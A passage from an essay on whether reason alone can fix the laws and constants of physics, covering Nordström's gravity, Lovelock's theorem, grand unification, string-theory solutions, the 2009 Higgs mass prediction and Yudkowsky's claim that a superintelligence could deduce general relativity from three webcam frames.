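|---|---|---|
| Nordström | −7 | 0 |
| Einstein and Grossmann (1913) | 18 | 0.87 |
| General relativity | 43 | 1.75 |
| Observed | 43 | 1.75 |

In Nordström's theory, Mercury's orbit turns the wrong way, by a sixth of the amount in general relativity. Light does not bend, because the curvature of space exactly cancels the Newtonian bending, whereas in general relativity it doubles that bending.

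The Einstein Papers' *Introduction to Volume* calls Nordström a serious competitor, since nobody had yet measured the bending of light and Einstein's theory had failed to explain Mercury's orbit. Nordström calculated in 1914 that the Earth's orbit should turn backwards by 0.0065 arcseconds a year, and thought this too small to matter. Norton points out that astronomers did not expect a theory of gravity to explain such tiny effects until general relativity did so. Observations of the 1919 eclipse then provided evidence, independent of planetary orbits, against Nordström's theory.

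A physicist in 1914 who relied on consistency, relativity, energy conservation and simplicity would have had good reason to choose Nordström's theory of gravity, which is false. But a physicist who also considered the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the advance of Mercury's perihelion could have rejected it at once. When there are only a few candidate theories, one accurate measurement can be enough to choose between them.

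### How far the premises determine Einstein's equations

In 1971 and 1972 the mathematician David Lovelock proved a theorem that supports a stronger claim for reason. In general relativity, ten numbers at each point, called the *metric*, determine the distances and times between neighbouring events. Einstein's equations relate the metric's curvature to the energy, momentum and stress of matter. Lovelock assumed that the gravitational side of the equations depends only on the metric and its first and second derivatives, which describe how it varies from point to point. He also assumed that this side is *divergence-free*, a mathematical condition that makes the equations fit the conservation of energy and momentum. In four dimensions it must then be

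*rG* + *qg*,

where *g* is the metric, *G* is a particular measure of its curvature called the Einstein tensor, and *r* and *q* are constants. These are Einstein's equations with a cosmological constant. Physicists still have to measure two numbers, the strength of gravity and the cosmological constant.

Physicists have built alternatives by dropping each premise in turn. One premise in *Hunting modifications of gravity* (2016) is that there is no *prior geometry*, meaning that no part of spacetime's shape is fixed before matter acts on it. *Local and Nonlocal Thermal Field Theory* (2019) discusses theories with higher derivatives.

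| Premise | A theory without it |
|---|---|
| Spacetime has four dimensions | Lovelock's theories for five or more dimensions |
| Only the metric describes gravity | Brans and Dicke's theory, with an added scalar |
| There is no prior geometry | Nordström's theory |
| No derivatives higher than the second appear | Stelle's fourth-order gravity |
| The gravitational side is divergence-free | Rastall's theory of 1972 |

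In *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (2016), Curiel replaces two of these premises with the requirement that the gravitational side have the same physical dimensions as the energy and stress of matter, so that both sides scale alike when the units change. His result then holds in any number of dimensions, and the limit on derivatives follows from the proof. The requirement also excludes the term *qg*, so Curiel counts the cosmological constant as part of the energy and stress on the other side. His premise seems more natural than Lovelock's limit on derivatives, but he still assumes that the metric alone describes gravity.

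*Would Two Dimensions be World Enough for Spacetime?* (2017) notes that many physicists see Lovelock's theorem as one of the strongest foundations for Einstein's equations, but argues that anyone who can question the theorem's assumptions in two dimensions can question them in four. Lovelock proved the theorem more than fifty years after Einstein found the equations, when physicists already knew which premises would lead to a successful theory.

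Another route to the equations starts from particles. In quantum theory a particle carries each force, and its mass and spin determine how the force behaves. Gravity acts across the solar system and beyond, so its particle must have no mass, or almost none. A particle with spin 1 would make masses repel each other, just as two positive charges do. A particle with spin 0 leads to a theory like Nordström's, in which starlight does not bend, and particles with spin above 2 cannot produce a long-range force. The particle must therefore have spin 2. In 1964 Steven Weinberg showed that a massless spin-2 particle must act equally strongly on every form of energy, so the equality of inertial and gravitational mass follows as a theorem. Gravity itself has energy, so it must also act on itself. In 1970 Stanley Deser showed that including this self-interaction consistently leads to Einstein's equations.

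This is remarkable because Einstein had taken the equality of inertial and gravitational mass from experience. But the argument assumes quantum mechanics and special relativity, and it relies on observations that gravity is long-range, attracts and bends light. The physicist Thanu Padmanabhan has also argued that the last step needs further assumptions about the form of the equations.

### Einstein's lecture of 1933

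In a lecture at Oxford on 10 June 1933, Einstein said he believed that nature realises the simplest conceivable mathematical ideas, and that in a certain sense "pure thought can grasp reality, as the ancients dreamed". For example, he said, anyone who assumes a curved four-dimensional spacetime and looks for the simplest laws its metric can obey will arrive at his theory of gravity. But he also said that logic alone gives no knowledge of the world, and that experience remains the only test of whether a mathematical construction is useful in physics. He had begun the lecture by advising his audience to judge physicists by what they do, not by what they say about their methods.

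Norton follows this advice and finds that Einstein had once believed nearly the opposite. In 1912 Einstein complained that the physicist Max Abraham had made up a theory of gravity out of "nothing but considerations of mathematical beauty", and admitted that it had fooled him too for two weeks. While searching for his own equations, he sometimes started from physical requirements and sometimes from natural mathematical expressions, and used each approach to check the other. When the two seemed to conflict in 1913, he trusted the physics. He told Besso in March 1914 that the mathematics had only been an obstacle, but by December 1915 he was telling him that the most obvious equations had been right.

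Einstein came to trust mathematical simplicity because of his own experience. That experience supports him up to a point, since he could have saved more than two years by trusting the mathematics in 1913. But he and Fokker had used the same mathematics to derive Nordström's theory, which is false even though it has only one field equation, *R* = *kT*, where general relativity has ten.

Einstein still rejected beautiful theories when they disagreed with observation. In 1918 Weyl proposed a geometry that united gravity with electromagnetism. Einstein called it a stroke of genius, but told Weyl that it was a grand achievement "except for the agreement with reality". In Weyl's theory, the rate of a clock depends on where it has been, so atoms of the same element with different histories would emit light of different colours. Hydrogen would then not have the sharp spectral lines that Balmer's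 formula describes.

Norton doubts that the success of general relativity shows that nature is mathematically simple. Mathematicians often improve their methods to suit a new theory, as they did for quantum mechanics, and the theory then looks simple. A single success may also be luck. Einstein tried his method again in his later search for a unified theory, and he failed.

### Elegant theories that failed

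People remember general relativity and forget most of the elegant theories that turned out to be false. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are rings of whirling motion in a perfect fluid that fills all space. Helmholtz had proved that such a ring would last forever, which explained why atoms seemed indestructible. Different knots in the rings might explain the different elements, and the rings' vibrations might explain spectra. The theory assumed only a fluid and the laws of motion. But Kelvin could not show that the rings were stable or use them to explain gravity, and he eventually gave the theory up. Even so, Michelson wrote in 1903 that one was tempted to say the theory ought to be true even if it was not.

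Norton raises a related problem. If only some true laws are simple in existing mathematics, physicists will mostly find those. Textbooks would then be full of simple laws even if most laws of nature were complicated.

Any estimate of how often principled reasoning succeeds must include the failures. Between 1912 and 1915 physicists proposed at least seven relativistic theories of gravity. One came from Abraham, one from Gustav Mie, two from Nordström and three from Einstein, including the one he developed with Grossmann. All of these men were capable physicists trying to reconcile gravity with relativity, but only Einstein's third theory survived.

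## Why unified theories have not fixed the constants of the Standard Model

The original Standard Model has 19 free parameters. *Grand Unified Theories* (Nagata, Hebecker and Hisano, 2025) lists three for the strengths of the forces and nine for the masses of the quarks, the electron and its two heavier relatives. Four more describe how quarks change from one kind into another, two belong to the Higgs particle, and one describes a possible asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the strong force. Neutrinos also have mass, which the original theory did not include. Describing their masses and mixing takes seven more numbers, or nine if neutrinos are their own antiparticles.

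Many physicists have hoped that a *unified theory*, which treats several forces as one, would determine all of these numbers. So far such theories have related a few of the constants to each other. String theory, the most ambitious of them, seems to allow an enormous number of sets of values.

### Einstein's unified field theory

In his *Autobiographical Notes* (1949), Einstein wrote of the constants that do not depend on the choice of units that "there are no arbitrary constants of this kind". He hoped for a complete theory in which changing the value of any such constant would destroy the theory. He admitted that he could base this hope only on faith in the simplicity of nature.

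Encouraged by general relativity, Einstein spent about three decades before his death in 1955 looking for a single theory of gravity and electromagnetism. In 1925 he tried dropping the symmetry that leaves the metric of general relativity with only 10 independent numbers. Without that symmetry the metric has 16, and the six extra numbers seemed to fit electromagnetism, since electric and magnetic fields have three components each. But the matching count was little evidence for the theory, as with Eddington's 136. Einstein moved on to other geometries and returned to this one in the 1940s. In 1953 Joseph Callaway found that in the later version the ordinary electric force would not act on charged particles.

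Einstein also hoped that particles would appear as solutions of his equations, with the right masses and charges. In 1925 he noticed that in such theories, every solution for a charged particle has a partner with the same mass and the opposite charge. This looked like a serious problem, because the proton is far heavier than the electron. The positron later turned out to be the electron's partner, but that did not explain the proton.

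By the mid-1930s physicists knew that two more forces, the strong and the weak, act inside nuclei, but Einstein included neither in his equations. He also expected quantum effects to follow from the finished theory, so he made little use of the evidence for them. Without the strong force, his theory could not have given the proton-electron mass ratio, and neither could Eddington's equation.

### Why the strength of a force depends on energy

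Later physicists tried to unify the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces and left gravity aside. These three forces have very different strengths in the laboratory, but their strengths change with energy.

In quantum theory, short-lived pairs of particles and antiparticles surround an electron. The positive ones shift slightly towards it and hide part of its charge. A particle that collides with the electron at higher energy gets deeper into this cloud, where less of the charge is hidden. This is why the fine-structure constant rises to 1/127.93 at 91 GeV, the energy of the Z boson. (A GeV is 1,000 MeV, and the proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV.) The strong force gets weaker at high energies because the particles that carry it have a strong charge of their own and spread that charge out.

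Electromagnetism in the Standard Model is a mixture of the weak force and a third force called hypercharge. Physicists can calculate how the strengths of the strong, weak and hypercharge forces change with energy, assuming that no undiscovered particles affect them. To a good approximation, the inverse of each strength changes by a fixed amount whenever the energy grows tenfold. The table starts from measured values at 91 GeV and uses the rates that Nagata and colleagues give.

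| Energy (GeV) | Inverse strength, strong | Inverse strength, weak | Inverse strength, hypercharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 8.5 | 29.6 | 59.0 |
| 10¹³ | 36.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 10¹⁷ | 47.0 | 47.0 | 36.4 |

The strengths of the three forces come much closer together at high energies, but they never all meet. Measurements in the 1970s were too rough to show this, so physicists could reasonably suppose that the three forces were really one.

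### SU(5)

In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces belong to a single symmetry group, SU(5). Each force in the Standard Model has its own group, and SU(5) is the smallest group of its type that contains all three. Because SU(5) is a single group, the theory has one unified force with a single strength.

SU(5) groups particles that had seemed unrelated into families. One family has five members: the electron, the neutrino and the antiparticle of the down quark, which comes in three varieties called colours. The charges in a family must add up to zero. The electron's charge is −1 and the neutrino's is 0, so each of the three antiquarks must have a charge of 1/3. This explains why the charges of the proton and the electron balance exactly. Physicists already knew that they balance, but the Standard Model does not explain it so simply.

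The theory also determines the *weak mixing parameter*, which is the strength of electromagnetism divided by the strength of the weak force. Because the theory has only one basic strength, this ratio depends on the charges in a family. The squares of the electric charges add up to 1 + 3 × 1/9 = 4/3. The electron and neutrino have weak charges of −1/2 and 1/2, and the antiquarks have none, so the squares of the weak charges add up to 1/2. Dividing 1/2 by 4/3 gives 3/8, or 0.375.

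This value holds only at the very high energy where the forces become one. Georgi, Quinn and Weinberg (1974), in *Hierarchy of Interactions in Unified Gauge Theories*, calculated how the forces' strengths change between that energy and laboratory energies. Quigg (2026), in *From the November Revolution toward the Millennium*, gives the resulting value at laboratory energies as about 0.20 to 0.21.

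The best measured value was then about 0.35, but it fell as experiments improved. According to *Low Energy Measurements of the Weak Mixing Angle* (2013), an experiment that found 0.22 ± 0.02 supported SU(5). This was impressive because theorists had published their prediction before the measurements moved towards it. More precise measurements went against the theory, and *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* (2009) describes the prediction as "near (but not near enough)". *The Standard Model and Beyond* gives 0.214 ± 0.004 for the simplest version of SU(5), while the measured value is now 0.23122 ± 0.00004.

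### The search for proton decay

SU(5) has 24 force-carrying particles. Twelve of them carry the known forces, and the other twelve, called X bosons, can turn quarks into electrons or neutrinos. A proton should therefore eventually decay, most often into a positron and a neutral pion. The proton's lifetime grows as the fourth power of the X boson's mass, so an X boson ten times heavier makes the proton last 10,000 times longer. Early estimates of this lifetime in the simplest version of SU(5) were around 10³¹ years.

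Nobody can watch one proton for that long, so experimenters watch many at once. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan monitors about 27,000 tonnes of water, which contain roughly 9 × 10³³ protons. If the average proton lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 900 of these would decay every year.

Experimenters had ruled out the original prediction by the mid-1980s, and Super-Kamiokande has since set much stricter limits. *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰* (2020) used data from 1996 to 2018 to set a lower limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years on the lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion, which is still the strictest limit for that decay. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e⁺π⁰π⁰ and p → μ⁺π⁰π⁰*, looked for decays that produce two pions. They found one candidate of each type, which is consistent with the background expected from atmospheric neutrinos.

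### Repairing SU(5)

The simplest SU(5) theory predicts that the electron, muon and tau have the same masses as the down, strange and bottom quarks, respectively, at the energy of unification. But when physicists use measured masses to calculate the masses at that energy, the tau is about twice as heavy as the bottom quark.

*Minimal SU(5) theory on the edge* (Senjanović and Zantedeschi, 2024) shows that a version of the theory remains viable if one adds terms representing the effects of unknown physics at still higher energies. These terms correct the mixing parameter and the masses, and let the proton live long enough to agree with experiment. But they also make the masses arbitrary, so the theory no longer predicts them. The modified theory can still be tested, because it would need a new particle lighter than about 100,000 GeV if experiments raised the limits on proton decay about tenfold.

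Another repair is *supersymmetry*, which gives every known particle an undiscovered partner. The partners change how the forces' strengths vary with energy, so that all three become equal near 2 × 10¹⁶ GeV. Given the other two strengths, the simplest calculation predicts a strength of 0.117 for the strong force at 91 GeV, and the measured value is 0.1180 ± 0.0009. This is the best quantitative evidence for unification. Nagata and colleagues call the near-perfect match partly accidental, because including smaller effects can raise the prediction to about 0.126, though unknown heavy particles could lower it again. Experimenters have found none of the partners, and general versions of supersymmetry add about a hundred free parameters.

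Even a successful unification of the three forces would remove few constants. It would replace their three strengths with one common strength and the energy at which the forces meet, which saves one number. Most of the Standard Model's parameters concern masses and mixing. Of the many attempts to explain the masses, Quigg writes, "I think we never got more out than we put in."

### One equation, many solutions

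String theory, which replaces particles with tiny vibrating strings, seemed to offer much more because its equations contain no adjustable dimensionless constants. Even how strongly strings interact depends on the value of a field, which can differ from one solution to another. In 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz found that mathematical consistency allowed only two symmetry groups in one class of string theories. Some physicists hoped that consistency would soon determine everything else.

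But the equations require nine dimensions of space, so six of them must be too small to see. The size of such dimensions can affect the constants, as it does in an older theory. In the 1920s Theodor Kaluza and Oskar Klein added one extra dimension, curled into a tiny circle, to general relativity. Motion around the unseen circle appears as electric charge. For a given strength of gravity, the basic unit of charge is inversely proportional to the circumference, so doubling the circumference makes the fine-structure constant a quarter as large. The equations have a solution for every circumference, so the constant still has to be measured.

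If a theory's equations have many solutions, and the constants differ from one solution to another, the equations do not determine the constants. Proving that no other equations are possible would not fix them, because the same equations can have many solutions. Newton's law of gravity, for example, allows a planet to orbit at any distance from the Sun. Kepler and Hegel looked for a rule that fixed the planets' distances, but these depend mainly on how the solar system formed.

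The constants might still be calculable. A theory might turn out to have only one stable solution, or a law about the beginning of the universe might select one of several. Either would be a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### Where 10⁵⁰⁰ comes from

The six extra dimensions of string theory can curl up in many ways, and their size and shape affect the masses and forces we observe. The curled-up space can have hundreds of holes. Fields similar to magnetic fields can pass through these holes, and quantum theory allows their *flux* only in whole-number amounts. The flux helps to hold the space in a definite shape. If a space has 500 holes and each can carry any of ten amounts of flux, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations, and each may lead to different constants.

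Raphael Bousso and Joseph Polchinski set out the basic argument in 2000. More careful estimates account for a limit on the total flux, but 10⁵⁰⁰ is still an illustrative figure, not a count. In 2015 Washington Taylor and Yi-Nan Wang estimated that a single geometry might allow 10²⁷²,⁰⁰⁰ combinations. However, Cumrun Vafa and others have argued since 2018 that string theory may have no stable solutions with a positive cosmological constant, which our universe appears to have.

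If there are 10⁵⁰⁰ solutions, existing measurements may be far too few to identify ours. Suppose the constants are spread evenly over their possible ranges. The cosmological constant is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller than simple estimates suggest, so requiring a value that small would leave about 10³⁸⁰ solutions. The other measured constants have roughly 100 significant digits between them, and matching each digit would rule out nine tenths of the remaining solutions, leaving about 10²⁸⁰. The true distribution is unknown, so this estimate shows only how large the problem could be.

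### The anthropic response

Some physicists, including Leonard Susskind, responded that many of these solutions may describe real regions of a much larger universe. Observers can exist only in regions where the constants allow them to, so they should not be surprised to find such constants. Dicke had explained Dirac's large numbers in a similar way, but his argument relied only on differences between times in one universe.

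The best evidence for this approach is an argument that Steven Weinberg published in 1987, before anyone had measured the cosmological constant. He calculated that a constant more than a few hundred times the present density of matter would have made space expand too fast for galaxies to form. If observers find themselves in a typical habitable region, the constant should not be enormously smaller than this limit. In 1998 astronomers found that the constant is about twice the density of matter.

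Lee Smolin objected that the upper limit follows from the observed existence of galaxies, without any reference to life. That is true of the limit, but Weinberg's expectation that the cosmological constant would not be far below it depends on there being many regions and a way to decide which are typical. Physicists have not agreed on how to decide this, because the larger universe may contain infinitely many regions of every kind. The result also changes if other constants vary. For instance, if matter in the early universe had been clumpier, galaxies could have formed despite a larger cosmological constant.

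Anthropic reasoning explains only constants that matter to life. The strong force's asymmetry between matter and antimatter could have been of order 1, but measurements of the neutron show it is less than about 10⁻¹⁰. Life could probably exist with a much larger value. David Gross has argued that physicists should keep looking for a principle that selects one solution instead of giving up on calculating the constants.

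### Quark masses from chosen solutions

Until recently, physicists could not calculate quark masses even for a single realistic string solution, because they did not know the exact geometry of the curled-up space. In *Computation of Quark Masses from String Theory*, Constantin and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to approximate the geometry and the fields in it. They then calculated the couplings that determine quark masses in one chosen model, with an estimated error of about 10 per cent.

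The calculated masses were not necessarily right. In the earlier model that *From Top to Bottom* (Chervonyi, Ruehle and Tomasev, 2026) re-examined, the top quark is at most about three times as heavy as the charm quark. At the energy of unification, it should be 200 to 350 times as heavy. At one point a rough approximation gave a ratio of 220, but solving the equations properly gave 2.1.

They then searched databases of 63,325 SU(5) models and 2,112 Standard Model ones for a geometry in which the up, charm and top quarks could all have mass. Only one passed every test. The table compares its masses with the measured ones.

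| Quark | Calculated mass | Measured mass |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 170.85 GeV | 172.57 GeV |
| Bottom | 4.56 GeV | 4.18 GeV |
| Charm | 1.300 GeV | 1.273 GeV |
| Strange | 0 | 93.5 MeV |
| Down | 0 | 4.70 MeV |
| Up | 2.51 MeV | 2.16 MeV |

This result shows that a string solution can produce four quark masses spread over nearly five powers of ten, which earlier calculations had failed to do. The failure of the other model shows that physicists can now rule out particular solutions. But the calculation did not predict the four masses, because a computer searched for values of the geometry's 14 adjustable numbers that gave realistic masses. Chervonyi and colleagues also chose how the Higgs fields combine, and they say they made these choices to fit the data. They have not shown that any physical process would settle the extra dimensions into this shape. The masses of the strange and down quarks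 need additions to the model that nobody has yet calculated.

### The Higgs mass prediction of 2009

Theorists did predict one constant closely before it was measured. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich (2009), in *Asymptotic safety of gravity and the Higgs boson mass*, predicted a mass of 126 GeV for the Higgs boson, with an uncertainty of a few GeV. Experimenters at the Large Hadron Collider discovered the particle in 2012, and its mass is about 125.2 GeV.

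The Higgs boson's mass depends on how strongly the Higgs field interacts with itself, and this strength changes with energy. If the Higgs boson is too light, the top quark's influence makes the strength negative at high energies, and empty space becomes unstable. The lightest mass that avoids this up to about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes important for particles, was estimated at about 126 GeV.

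Shaposhnikov and Wetterich gave a reason why the mass should be exactly this minimum. They assumed that gravity is *asymptotically safe*, meaning that its strength, measured relative to the energy of a collision, approaches a fixed value at very high energies instead of growing without limit. Gravity could then force the self-interaction to be almost zero at 10¹⁹ GeV. At lower energies the top quark's influence makes the self-interaction positive, and its value at those energies gives the Higgs mass.

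| Assumptions | Measured inputs |
|---|---|
| Gravity is asymptotically safe | The top quark's mass |
| No new physics appears at energies between the weak force's scale and gravity's | The strengths of the strong, weak and hypercharge forces |
| Gravity makes those three forces and the top quark's coupling fade away at extremely high energies | The energy scale of the weak force |
| Gravity drives the Higgs self-interaction towards zero as the energy falls towards 10¹⁹ GeV | The strength of gravity |

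The last assumption is crucial because if gravity had the opposite effect on the self-interaction, the theory would allow any mass from 126 to 174 GeV. Existing calculations favoured the assumed effect, but they were approximate.

The prediction deserves credit because nobody could have adjusted it to fit the discovery. A number picked at random between 114 GeV, the lower limit from earlier experiments, and 174 GeV would have come within 1 GeV of the true mass about one time in 30. But physicists had published dozens of predictions by then, so one of them might well have been close by luck. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich also point out that a different hypothesis from the 1990s, about the stability of empty space, leads to the same mass. The match therefore does not favor their account of gravity over that hypothesis.

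The prediction has also become less accurate. The predicted Higgs mass rises by about 2 GeV for every extra GeV in the top quark's mass, which they took to be 171.3 GeV. With the present value of 172.57 GeV, their formula gives about 128.7 GeV, with a theoretical uncertainty of 2.2 GeV. *Higgs boson mass and new physics* (2012) used improved calculations and got about 128.4 GeV. Kwapisz got about 130 GeV in *Asymptotic safety, the Higgs mass and beyond the Standard Model physics* (2019). Kwapisz recovers the observed mass by adding an undiscovered particle, but that means dropping the assumption that nothing new appears below the energies where gravity matters.

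## The claim that a superintelligence could infer physics from a few observations

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. This claim is weaker than those of Eddington and Dirac, who imagined an intelligence and a mathematician that could deduce physics without observing anything. It is still very strong, and physicists and programmers have argued about it for years.

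### What Yudkowsky claimed

The superintelligence in the example is *Bayesian*, meaning it gives every hypothesis a probability and uses the rules of probability to revise it as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky wrote that by the third frame, general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though perhaps a less probable one than Newtonian mechanics. He added that the superintelligence might guess the theory from a single frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

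The claim that a superintelligence could infer a theory from a few observations could mean that the theory occurs to it as one of many ideas worth considering, that it gives the theory a probability large enough to affect its plans, such as one in a hundred, or that it establishes that the theory is true. Yudkowsky's wording rules out the third meaning, but people sometimes remember him as saying that a superintelligence could infer the laws of physics from one frame of video.

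Yudkowsky makes the claim partway through a story in which human beings with an average IQ of 140 stand for an AI. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one every second, and spell out a binary message. After a month and a half people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of 256 rows and 512 columns. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists compare them and work out that they show objects in a five-dimensional space. They also work out how those objects move. The senders, who stand for us, turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens who are simulating humanity, and the humans outwit them.

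### Short laws and large pictures

Yudkowsky argued that the laws of physics are not very complicated, and that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information he observed. The mathematics would not hold a superintelligence back, since Riemann had described curved spaces long before Einstein needed them. A picture also contains far more bits than it takes to write down the laws.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, estimated that the laws of physics, written as a program to simulate a universe with the Standard Model and gravity, would take about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest possible version might be a tenth of that. He called these figures rule-of-thumb guesses. The table compares them with three uncompressed frames from a basic webcam.

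| Item | Size in bits |
|---|---|
| Three frames of 640 × 480 pixels, at 24 bits a pixel | 22,000,000 |
| Standard Model and gravity, simple program | 160,000 |
| Standard Model and gravity, shortest program (a guess) | 16,000 |

In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), Yudkowsky explained why the number of bits matters. Picking out one hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test that a false hypothesis passes one time in a million provides only about 20 bits, so about 100 of the false hypotheses would pass it. He argued that people need this much evidence even to notice the right hypothesis, let alone confirm it.

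Most of the bits from the webcam do not count as evidence, as the theory behind the argument shows. If they all did, three frames would be more than enough to pick out a law of 160,000 bits.

### Solomonoff induction

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. *Solomonoff induction* treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what the reasoner will observe. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula

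*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*),

where the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with the observed bits *x*. A program therefore loses half its weight for each extra bit of length. The reasoner discards the programs that got an observation wrong and predicts the next bit from the combined weight of the rest.

Suppose that 1,024 programs of equal length are left, and that at each step half of the remaining programs predict a 1 and half predict a 0. One observed bit leaves 512 programs, two leave 256, and ten leave one. Now suppose the camera sends every bit twice, and all the programs allow for this. Any program that predicts the first copy correctly also predicts the second correctly, so it takes 20 bits to narrow the programs down to one.

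If two programs predict exactly the same observations, no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights. If one program is ten bits longer than the other, it stays 1,024 times less probable.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, that repetition adds nothing, and that a bit provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. The 22 million bits are therefore only an upper limit on the evidence in the frames.

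No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains part of the reason with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that runs on a computer, a program can generate a sequence of bits in which each bit is the one to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor never learns to predict this sequence. So every computable predictor fails on some patterns that a computer can generate, while Solomonoff's ideal predictor eventually learns them all. Computers can produce estimates that eventually settle on the ideal predictions, but nobody can tell in general how close the current estimate is.

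The ideal also depends on the choice of programming language. General relativity would be extremely short in a language with a single command for Einstein's equations. Sterkenburg points out that for any particular sequence of observations, two languages can give probabilities that differ by any factor. The effect of the choice shrinks only as the data accumulate. The main guarantee is also about the long run. The method converges to correct beliefs for data from any computable source (Leike and Hutter, 2015, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*), but not necessarily by the third frame.

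Yudkowsky was using Solomonoff induction as an upper bound, so his argument doesn't require that a machine could reach it. He said he would bet that no superintelligence will ever come close. But a bound that high does little to show what a real machine could work out from three frames.

### What three frames contain

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a reply, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* Titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the reasoner would think Newton's law of gravity very likely after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of grass. Titotal acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant only that the equations would occur to the reasoner. But a monkey at a typewriter could produce the equations, so titotal thought the important question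 was whether the frames give the reasoner usable knowledge.

The reply concedes that a superintelligence could learn a lot from a few frames. One frame rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, patches near its middle move further than patches near its edge, while some disappear around one side and new ones appear on the other. From this, a superintelligence could infer that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. A third frame would show that the apple's speed is changing.

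At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest in the first frame has fallen 5.4 millimetres by the second and 21.8 by the third. These three positions give a value for the acceleration, but any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether it is constant. After a few more frames, there is little left to learn from the fall. titotal asks what frame 21 could add to the first 20, and notes that a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a cheap one if the lens cap is on.

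Many laws fit such a fall. The camera might be in a spaceship that is speeding up, the ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or objects might accelerate downwards unless something stops them. Newton's explanation needs an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, with its centre millions of times further away than anything in the picture.

The frames also cannot show how gravity changes with distance. Over the 21.8-millimetre drop, an inverse-square pull towards the Earth's centre would move the apple about 0.025 nanometres further than a constant pull, and an inverse-cube pull about 0.037 nanometres further. An atom is about 0.1 nanometres across, and one pixel might cover a millimetre. Newton's and Einstein's predictions differ by far less still if both start from the same measured acceleration.

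The reasoner also could not see that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. If nothing else acted on them for ten seconds, each would move about a billionth of a metre. (The figure in the reply is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is billions of times stronger. On video, the two apples fall side by side and do not approach each other, which would look like evidence against Newton's law to someone who had never heard of the Earth. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, but he needed a delicate torsion balance, a very heavy ball and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

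### Which law is simpler

Some readers thought the reply underestimated how far a superintelligence could get by reasoning about likely laws. One pointed out that it would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the picture, so an unseen planet would not seem strange. Another said that an inverse-square law is natural in three-dimensional space, as Kant had argued. The physicist agreed that this law would be worth considering, but answered that nothing in three frames suggests the force varies with distance.

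A third reader suggested that general relativity might be as simple as Newton's theory to a mind that knew curved geometry as well as we know flat geometry. Einstein's equations are short, and Solomonoff induction does not penalise a theory for being slow to calculate with. The reply was that anyone simulating an apple in a room would leave out both theories and use a constant downward force. General relativity was the simplest explanation of everything Einstein knew, including Maxwell's theory and the constant speed of light, but three frames of an apple do not include those facts.

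Yudkowsky had made a similar point the day before he published his story. In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), he argued that Einstein found the law of gravity by studying what other physical laws had in common. A reasoner that has seen only an apple has no other laws to study. The reader who defended the simplicity of general relativity avoided defending the claim about three frames and said it might be an overstatement.

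### The cost of the camera, the planet and the apple

Another reader argued that an ideal reasoner should have far more data than it needs, because general relativity probably takes less than a kilobyte to specify, while images can supply a couple of megabytes. The best reply was that the laws of physics alone do not predict pixels. A program that uses those laws to predict an image must also specify that there is a camera, where it points, and that it is on a planet with apples, which could take many more bits than the laws. The reasoner might then prefer a program with worse physics that generates the picture more directly. The reader who had compared the sizes thought a megabyte might cover the extra description, but neither person had calculated it.

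Hutter had looked at part of this problem. He argued that a theory of everything is useless for prediction until it also specifies where the observer is, and he found that this can take few bits. A program that generates the whole universe also generates the objects in it, such as apples, so they need no separate description. It can also number the stars in the order they formed. Picking out the Sun from about 3 × 10²² stars then takes 75 bits, the Earth from eight planets takes 3, and one person from 7 billion takes 33.

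But these counts leave out random events and the limits of the observer's senses, which Hutter deals with separately. In quantum mechanics, the laws and the starting conditions do not determine which apples grow. The program would have to list the outcomes of many chance events or divide its probability among all the apples that might have grown. This could require more information than the laws and the observer's location combined.

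If the computation is manageable, the apple's existence could support the laws, and its fall would add little evidence. One reader argued that a purely Newtonian world could not contain apples or grass, which need chemistry and nuclear reactions, so a reasoner that had explored many possible worlds would favour quantum mechanics and general relativity. This argument supports quantum mechanics more than general relativity, since Newton's gravity could hold a star like the Sun together.

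In the pictures titotal used, the apple came from a computer animation and the grass from a project in a graphics program, and neither used Newton's or Einstein's theory of gravity. A reasoner that sees only pictures cannot easily tell an apple from an animation of one. It could still argue that somebody must have made the animation in a universe where computers are possible, but many different laws of physics might allow that.

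### Learning from light

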